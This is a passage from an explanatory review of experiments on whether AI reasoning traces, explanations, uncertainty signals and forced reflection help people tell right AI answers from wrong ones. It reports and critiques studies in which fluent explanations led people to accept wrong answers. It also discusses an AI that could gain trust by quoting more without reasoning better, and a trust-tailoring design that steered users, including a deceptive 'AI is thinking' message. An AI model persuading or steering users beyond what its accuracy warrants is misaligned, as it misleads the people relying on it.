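Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed people full reasoning traces. Each participant judged whether a model's answers to eight problems were correct, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. The problems came from a very hard entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Participants had finished high school and had some background in science and maths, but were unlikely to be able to solve them.

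The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only DeepSeek-R1's answer. Each of the other groups also saw one of the following: the full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a one-sided explanation arguing that the answer was right, or a two-sided explanation with arguments for and against it. Other models wrote the summaries and explanations after R1 had answered.

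Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative" because they make people more likely to accept an answer, whether it is right or wrong. Their figures don't support their further claim that only two-sided explanations improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

One of their tables gives precision, the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall, the share of right answers that people accepted. Because half of the answers were right, these also determine how many wrong ones people accepted:

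wrong answers accepted = recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

For full traces, recall was 76.0% and precision 57.9%, so people accepted about 55% of the wrong answers. The same calculation for every group gives:

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 0.19 |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 0.32 |
| One-sided explanation | 75% | 58% | 0.46 |
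| Two-sided explanation | 68% | 47% | 0.54 |
| Full trace | 76% | 55% | 0.57 |

Full traces raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong answers by only 2. If the traces had persuaded people without informing them, both would have risen by similar amounts. People who saw full traces judged 60.4% of answers correctly, as did people who saw two-sided explanations, compared with 53.8% for people who saw only the answer. Traces made people more willing to accept answers, and two-sided explanations made them more cautious about wrong ones, but both improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones by about the same estimated amount.

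Another table in the paper gives acceptance rates directly, and its slightly different numbers are even more favorable to traces. People accepted 54.0% of wrong answers with a trace and 54.2% without one. In the same table, people who saw summaries accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw only the answer, although the paper says that only two-sided explanations had this effect.

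The paper's main measure, "false trust", is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw no explanation, and between 40.9% and 43.9% in the other groups. Palod and colleagues nevertheless write in the introduction that traces and explanations significantly increased false trust. In a footnote, they attribute the high rate in the no-explanation group to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects. But they recruited all five groups in the same way and assigned people at random, so limited knowledge can't explain why that group's rate was higher than the others'.

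The experiment does not establish that any of these formats helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, or that full traces fail to. The results include no significance tests, and each group judged only about 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. If every judgement is treated as independent, the apparent improvement in telling the two apart is about 1.4 times its standard error with full traces, and about the same with two-sided explanations. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because each person gave eight of the judgements. The evidence that traces increase acceptance of right answers is stronger, at about 2.3 standard errors.

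Participants' ratings support the narrower criticism that people acted as if the feeling of having followed a trace's reasoning were much stronger evidence than it was. After each judgement, they said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The published figures imply that they found the trace helpful for about 62% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones. By the odds formula given earlier, a trace that seems helpful should raise the probability that an answer is right from 50% to about 55%. Yet people accepted 87% of the answers whose traces they found helpful. Part of the link between helpfulness and acceptance may run the other way, because people who had just rejected an answer might not want to call its trace helpful.

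### More confidence, and sometimes more accuracy

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tracked how each person's confidence changed after seeing an explanation, which the experiments above do not show. They gave 27 master's students visual puzzles, each a grid of shapes with one panel missing, and the students had to work out the pattern and choose the missing panel. Students answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's choice, and a third time after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a few lines of reasoning from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap showing which parts of the picture had affected a specialised model's choice.

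| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Students became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but no more confident. Reading the explanation then produced a statistically significant rise in confidence, with no further gain in accuracy. In cases where a student had first disagreed with the AI, accuracy after the explanation stayed at 34% when the AI was wrong and fell from 65% to 62% when it was right, so there was no sign that explanations helped students catch mistakes.

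Sceptics of explanations would predict this pattern. But as in the dermatologists' experiment, some of the change may have come from seeing the same case again. With only 27 students, a small gain or loss in accuracy could also have gone unnoticed.

Cohen and colleagues then compared several ways of helping people with the same kind of puzzle. They randomly assigned 100 students to five groups of 20 and chose puzzles on which the AI was right 60% of the time. Students working alone solved 24.6% of the puzzles. Those who saw the AI's answer, with or without additional information, solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. None of the types of additional information significantly improved results over showing the answer alone.

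Two of the additions produced noticeably different results, though the differences weren't significant. Students who saw written explanations chose the AI's answer in 84% of the cases where it was right, but found the right answer in only 16% of the cases where it was wrong. For students who saw the probability that the AI gave to each option, these figures were 76% and 38%. The researchers also calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5% under a rule that accepted the AI's answer whenever one option was far more probable than the next, and otherwise kept the student's answer. They calculated this afterwards from the probability group's responses, so nobody has yet shown that the rule would do as well with new people.

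A third experiment used LSAT questions instead of visual puzzles and had a very different result. Its 80 students worked with ChatGPT-5, and the AI was again right 60% of the time.

| What people saw with the AI's answer | Chose its answer when it was right | Found the right answer when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The AI's own explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
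| Expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

People who read the AI's explanations made better use of its right answers and recovered from more of its mistakes. Being more willing to agree with the AI can't produce both effects. Their accuracy was also higher than the AI's 60%, so they did better than they would have by accepting every answer.

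The study is small, with 20 students per group and ten questions. The advantage in overall accuracy was statistically significant. For recovery from mistakes, the paper reports the same test statistic as for accuracy, so one of the two is probably a copying error. If responses are treated as independent, the rise in the recovery rate from 27.5% to 47.5% is roughly 2.7 standard errors, which would be unlikely to occur by chance alone. Even with the explanations, people failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

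Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit verbal problems better than visual ones. A reader can compare an argument about a passage with the passage itself, but has to translate a description of shapes back into a picture. They also note that the puzzles and the LSAT questions involved different models and explanations of different quality, so the type of task may not be the reason for the difference.

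These experiments also differed in where the explanations of wrong answers came from. In the LSAT study by Bansal and colleagues, a researcher wrote an argument for each wrong option. Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT to say why a wrong answer was correct. In both studies, the explanations were written to defend an answer chosen in advance. ChatGPT-5's explanations and DeepSeek-R1's traces were for answers the models had reached themselves, so readers might have been able to see where the reasoning went wrong. This can't fully account for the results, since Claude also explained its own answers to the visual puzzles, and students caught few of its mistakes. Researchers could test the idea by showing people both kinds of explanation for the same wrong answers.

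### Can explanations calibrate trust at all?

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper with several dozen authors, list five assumptions of the field that they consider false, including that explanations can calibrate users' trust. They are criticizing explanations added after the fact to models too complex to read, rather than models simple enough to be understood directly.

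Afroogh and colleagues rely mainly on an experiment in which people treated explanations as a general sign of competence instead of judging what each one said. When the AI was wrong, those people performed best under the conditions they liked and trusted least. They also cite a neuroradiology study in which fluent explanations from GPT-4 encouraged doctors to defer to wrong recommendations. In another study they cite, 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure, and a biased AI that explained itself lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. That figure doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations, because the biased predictions alone could have lowered accuracy.

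Much of the other evidence also suggests that explanations do little to help people tell right answers from wrong ones. In the studies Haag rated as having low risk of bias, explanations barely improved accuracy. Kim and colleagues' participants thought right and wrong answers were equally well justified. People who saw an AI's reasoning followed the AI more, even when they knew what it was missing.

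But "cannot" is a much stronger claim than "usually does not", and a few good counterexamples would refute it. The LSAT experiment with ChatGPT-5 may be one, although a larger study should repeat it before anyone relies on it heavily. Kim and colleagues' experiment with self-contradictory explanations may be another. The content of these explanations led people to rely less on wrong answers, which shouldn't happen if readers respond only to the presence of an explanation. An average effect near zero could also mean that explanations help in some settings and mislead in others, and the results Haag combined did vary more than chance would produce.

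Instead of explanations, Afroogh and colleagues want experts to test and certify AI systems, much as regulators approve medicines. People have taken paracetamol safely for decades although scientists don't fully understand how it works. Certification would give users a sound basis for trusting a system in general but, as with any track record, a doctor couldn't use it to identify which diagnoses are wrong.

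Their discussion of the fifth assumption also reaches a milder conclusion than its heading suggests. They write that calibrating trust requires interactive safeguards, such as making users say why a recommendation might be wrong before they accept it. This is an objection to explanations that people can read passively and then agree with, as nearly all of those in the experiments above were.

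## What helps trust follow accuracy?

A user who can check an AI system's answer in a few seconds doesn't have to judge it by how convincing it sounds. Few of the explanations in the experiments above made checking that easy. Other measures warn users that an answer may be wrong, or make them think before they accept it. Any of these measures could also make people reject more correct answers.

### Explanations that make checking cheap

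In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people who accept wrong answers have often chosen not to check them. Checking takes effort, and people make that effort if being right is worth enough to them.

Suppose a right answer is worth £1 to a user and the AI is right 80% of the time. Accepting every answer earns the user 80p on average. If checking raises the user's accuracy to 95%, it earns 15p more. Someone who would pay 40p to avoid the effort of checking will accept the answer unchecked, which is a sensible decision. An explanation that cuts the cost of the effort to 10p makes checking worthwhile. So does raising the value of a right answer to £3, because checking then earns an extra 45p. In general, checking pays if

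value of a right answer × (accuracy with checking − accuracy without checking) > cost of checking

If a correct answer earns £1 and checking the AI's answers raises accuracy from 98% to 99%, checking earns an average of only 1p more per answer. As AI systems improve, people have less reason to check them, so they may miss a larger share of the remaining mistakes.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this account with mazes. Participants had to find the real exit among four, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path to the exit the AI suggested, which crossed a wall whenever the AI was wrong. In the first study, with 340 people, the highlighted path had no detectable effect on how often people accepted wrong answers on small and medium-sized mazes. On the largest mazes, which take a lot of work to solve alone, people accepted fewer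 wrong answers when they saw the path.

Later studies varied how much effort checking took and how much people earned for being right. Written directions ("left, up, right"), which are tedious to follow, worked no better than showing the answer alone. People accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent. They also valued explanations that saved them effort, and gave up about two cents more per maze for a highlighted path than for written directions.

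These studies were designed to measure how often people accepted wrong answers, which would also fall if people became warier of every answer. That probably isn't what happened on the largest mazes, because highlighted paths also raised people's overall accuracy there. But the conditions were ideal, since the path always exposed the AI's mistake. In one version the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer, but a system that could mark its own mistakes this way could also have avoided them.

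*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. The same kind of explanation may do this for one task but not another. For example, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source can confirm where Einstein was born, but highlighted words in a film review show what influenced the model without confirming whether the reviewer liked the film.

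Fok and Weld listed 29 results from earlier experiments. In five of them, the explanations let people check the AI's answers, and people with the AI's help did better than either people or the AI alone. In 21, neither was true. In the other three, people with the AI's help did better than either alone, but they also did so when they saw only the AI's answers and confidence.

This pattern fits the theory, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and it's easy to make that judgement fit a known result. They classed the explanations of LSAT questions in Bansal and colleagues' experiment as not allowing it. Yet ChatGPT-5's explanations of LSAT questions later seemed to help students recover from its mistakes.

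A prediction made in advance would be a better test, and Fok and Weld offer one. Suppose people have to say which of three exits from a maze is nearest. Showing them the path to the exit the AI chose shouldn't help much, because they would still have to find the other two paths. Showing them the shortest path to all three exits should help.

Explanations that people can verify could make even a poor AI useful. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that is right only 10% of the time, but users can always tell when it is right. Someone who is 80% accurate alone would reach 82% with its help, and someone who is 50% accurate would reach 55%. Both would accept every right answer and reject every wrong one, so the large gap between them comes from their own skill.

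Checking an AI's explanation doesn't always show whether its answer is right. In a maze, for example, a path that crosses a wall is wrong, but the exit it leads to may be correct. Someone who rejects an answer because its explanation is bad may be rejecting a correct answer, and still has to solve the problem.

### Evidence beside the answer

For factual questions, a passage that supports the answer can serve the same purpose as the highlighted path. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AI, Take the Wheel*, using quiz tournaments where 23 experienced players formed teams with AI systems. On some questions, the human players first agreed on their own answer. They then saw answers from two AI teammates, along with each AI's confidence and explanation, and chose a final answer. The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Always choosing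 the better of the two AI answers would have scored 77.6%.

Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an AI's explanation cited specific clues from the question. They rarely gave up right answers for wrong ones (1.7% of the time), but the 12% figure doesn't show whether cited clues contributed to those switches. The explanations also weren't assigned at random. Clues may be easier for an AI to cite when the question is easy, which would make the citations look more helpful than they were.

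Players also responded to the appearance of evidence. The presence of quotes in an explanation was among the best predictors of whether teams chose its answer, while coherent reasoning was among the best predictors of whether the answer was right. Only the use of evidence from the question ranked highly for both. An AI that learned to quote more without reasoning better might therefore gain more trust than its accuracy warrants.

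*Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) tested explanations of AI-written search answers. In each comparison, crowd workers saw two answers to the same question, one better sourced or more complete, and said which they trusted more. They then judged the same pair with truthful explanations added, such as a list of supporting passages or a warning that the answer had no traceable origin. Workers trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and 165 of 300 with them.

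A general rise in trust can't explain this change, because workers were choosing between a better answer and a worse one. But only 21 people took part, and some of the change may have come from seeing each pair twice. Workers still failed to prefer the better answer in 45% of comparisons, even though the notes came close to identifying it. Some preferred the worse answer because it was clearer or more practical, and some said sources don't matter for subjective questions. An answer without sources can still be true, so the experiment tested trust in well-supported answers more than trust in accurate ones.

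People use evidence more when it is easy to reach. According to *Show me the evidence*, only 10% to 28% of people in earlier studies clicked on links to outside sources. In its own fact-checking experiment, the documents were in the same window as the AI's verdict, and all but three of the 208 participants opened at least one. Participants chose to use 73% of correct verdicts and 36% of wrong ones, which gives a d' (a measure of how well they told the two apart) of about 1.0. The d' was almost the same with and without written explanations.

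That is better discrimination than Palod and colleagues found in any group; their highest d' was 0.57. Access to evidence may be the reason, but everyone in the fact-checking experiment had it, so there was no comparison group without it. Or the claims may have been easier to judge. Participants could also choose to do more research instead of using a verdict, and might do so without thinking the verdict was wrong.

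### Signals of uncertainty

Users can't check every answer, so it would help them to know which ones most need checking. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested whether users could identify those answers from a model's confidence. Their 72 participants used details from the 1994 US census to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. After each prediction, they chose whether to keep it or use a model's. Half of them saw the model's confidence, given as the number of times out of ten it was right about similar people.

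Participants who saw the model's confidence used its predictions much more often when that confidence was above 80%. Those who didn't see it relied on the predictions about equally at all confidence levels. The model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, so showing it made people rely more on the predictions that were more likely to be right. However, showing it didn't make people's final predictions more accurate.

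This was probably because the same cases were hard for people and the model. When the model was confident, people mostly agreed with it already, and when it was unsure, their own predictions were no better. A warning that the AI may be wrong improves a decision only if the user has a better answer or can find one. Zhang and colleagues also tested explanations that showed how each detail had affected the prediction. These had no detectable effect on people's accuracy or on when they relied on the model, but only nine people saw them.

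Language models can also express doubt in words. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% that began "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% that began "I am certain it's". They also relied on 68% of answers that began "I would answer it's", so people seem to treat an answer with no stated doubt as fairly confident. The reanalysis by Steyvers and colleagues suggested that such phrases are useful when they match the model's own certainty.

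*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested a model's expressions of uncertainty in an experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions. The expressions reduced reliance on wrong answers and raised people's accuracy, particularly when phrased in the first person. The gain in accuracy suggests that people didn't just become warier, though wariness alone can raise accuracy if the model is wrong often enough.

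Microsoft gives such phrases as an example in its design guidance, but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with a system's actual users. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) explains that signals of uncertainty can backfire by making a model seem inaccurate and unhelpful, which turns people against its advice in general. In the paper's tests with LSAT questions, a disclaimer about relying on the model did better. It was the only measure with which people gained significantly less confidence from following wrong advice than from following right advice. This evidence is weak because the study compared several measures and a difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

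Trust also depends on which parts of an answer a system marks as uncertain. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), some people saw uncertainty marked on tokens, the small pieces of text a model generates, while others saw it marked on the relations the answer described. People who saw marked tokens agreed with the AI more often and were more confident in their own answers. Perhaps they took the unmarked words as reliable. In every group, people were more confident when the model was right than when it was wrong.

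Confidence scores from different AI systems may not be comparable. One quiz question in Gor and colleagues' tournaments asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other gave the correct answer, nitrogen, with 87%. When humans and AI disagreed, using the AI's confidence to choose between their answers worked about as well as guessing.

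Teams switched to a right answer 82% of the time when both of their AI teammates gave it, but only 45% of the time when the AIs disagreed. But when both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams gave up right answers more than 10% of the time.

### Making users think first

Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that users have to think before they accept its advice. For example, the system might make them wait for an explanation or commit to their own answer first. In the cost-benefit account, this makes it less attractive to accept an answer without checking it, because a user who has to wait anyway loses little by using the time to think.

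Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several forms of cognitive forcing in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, people accepted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so much of the effect may have come from people being more cautious overall rather than better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least. A company that chose its design by user satisfaction would therefore tend to reject the most effective versions, and users might switch to a less demanding system if they could.

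The benefits went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking (a trait called need for cognition). Explanations that are easy to check may do more for people who enjoy it less. On medium-sized mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that highlighted paths made less difference to people with a higher need for cognition, perhaps because they were already willing to trace the route themselves. This came from an exploratory analysis, and the planned test on the largest mazes found no such pattern.

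Making people answer first doesn't guarantee they will catch mistakes. The participants who played hiring managers also answered first, yet seeing the AI's reasoning still made them follow it more. Thinking first helps only if users know enough to find something wrong with the advice.

### Fitting help to the user's trust

Cognitive forcing slows everyone down, including people who are already too wary of an AI. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tried giving different help to people with low and high trust. Each layperson answered 30 science questions, and each doctor diagnosed 30 fictional patients. For each case, they answered, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and answered again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

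In one study, doctors' use of an AI's diagnostic advice varied with their trust in it. When they initially disagreed with the AI, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% otherwise. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

When trust fell below 5, the system added an explanation supporting its answer, and people rejected between 13% and 31% fewer right answers, depending on the task and the AI. When trust rose above 8, the system added reasons why its answer might be wrong, and people accepted between 10% and 23% fewer wrong answers. In both situations, the combined rate of these two errors fell and final decisions became more accurate.

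Always giving everyone the same explanations worked less well. Doctors' accuracy fell when they saw a supporting explanation for every case. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that constant explanations exposed people to many misleading ones, which made them trust explanations less.

The pattern also held when a real language model, Llama 3.1, answered the science questions:

| Cases where the person and the AI first disagreed | No added help | Help fitted to trust |
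|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong answers accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Accuracy when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

By the test described earlier, people can tell right advice from wrong if their AI reliance and self-reliance add up to more than 100%. When trust was low or high, the total rose from 116.5% without added help to 131.8% with fitted help. The fitted help therefore made people better at telling right advice from wrong, rather than just more or less willing to accept advice in general.

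A weakness of these comparisons is that the help could affect people's later trust. Although the researchers assigned people to groups at random, the low-trust or high-trust cases may therefore have involved different kinds of people in each group. High trust can also be justified. If an AI is right 98% of the time, arguing against its answers whenever a user trusts it will mostly cast doubt on correct ones. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge this and suggest comparing users' trust with the AI's accuracy.

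The technique also raises an ethical objection, because a system that picks arguments to suit a particular user is steering that user. A doctor who distrusts the system may hear only the case for a wrong diagnosis, and a company could use the same technique to make people accept more of its product's answers. Srinivasan and Thomason say they want to prompt careful thought, not to force users to behave in a certain way. They recommend telling users that the system is tracking their trust, and they oppose misrepresenting what the AI believes.

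One of their own experiments shows how easily a designer can cross that line. When trust was low, the system displayed "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds although it was doing no extra reasoning, and the message didn't help. When trust was high, a ten-second pause that involved no deception gave users time to consider the advice, which reduced acceptance of wrong answers and improved accuracy.

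The objection doesn't rule out all fitted help. Teachers also help timid students differently from overconfident ones. Whether such help is acceptable depends on whether it is true, whether users know why they are getting it, and whether they can ask for the other side of the argument. It also depends on the designer's aim, which outsiders can test by checking whether the help improves decisions or only makes users accept the AI's advice more often. Giving everyone two-sided explanations would avoid much of the problem, but Srinivasan and Thomason found that counter-arguments helped less when shown in every case than when shown only at moments of high trust.

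### When nobody can check the answer soon

All of these measures depend on conditions that many real decisions don't meet:

| Measure | What it requires | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations that make checking cheap | An answer that is easier to check than to find | Forecasts, and judgements with no agreed answer |
| Evidence beside the answer | Reliable sources that users read | Sources that look relevant but don't support the answer |
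| Signals of uncertainty | Confidence that matches accuracy, and a user who can do better on doubtful cases | Cases that are hard for both the AI and the user |
| Making users think first | Time, patience and some knowledge of the subject | Users who can't judge the advice or who avoid the system |
| Help fitted to trust | A good estimate of the user's trust, and a way to tell whether it is too high or too low | High trust in a very accurate AI, or low trust in a poor one |

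Srinivasan and Thomason had users report their trust after every case, which few people would do in ordinary use. When the researchers tried to estimate trust from users' interactions with the AI, their best method's estimates correlated at only 0.51 with the reported ratings. Users also learned the correct answer after each case, so their trust could respond to the AI's real accuracy. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that most real settings don't provide such prompt feedback.

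Forecasts are harder still, because users can't verify an outcome that depends partly on chance, even with a perfect explanation. Fok and Weld describe two loan applications with identical details and the same AI recommendation. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so accepting the advice is right in one case and wrong in the other. Fok and Weld therefore suggest judging the user's strategy instead of the outcome. A user should accept the AI's advice when it can be expected to do better than their own judgement.

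To follow this strategy, a loan officer needs to know how accurate the AI is on similar applications, and how accurate their own judgment is. It may take years to learn which borrowers repay, and the bank may have replaced the model by then. Until enough results come in, nobody can tell whether the new model is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. In the meantime, the officer can check the facts behind a recommendation, such as whether the shop's income is steady and whether its older loan ends in the spring. This will catch some mistakes, but the officer still won't know whether the shop will be open in five years.
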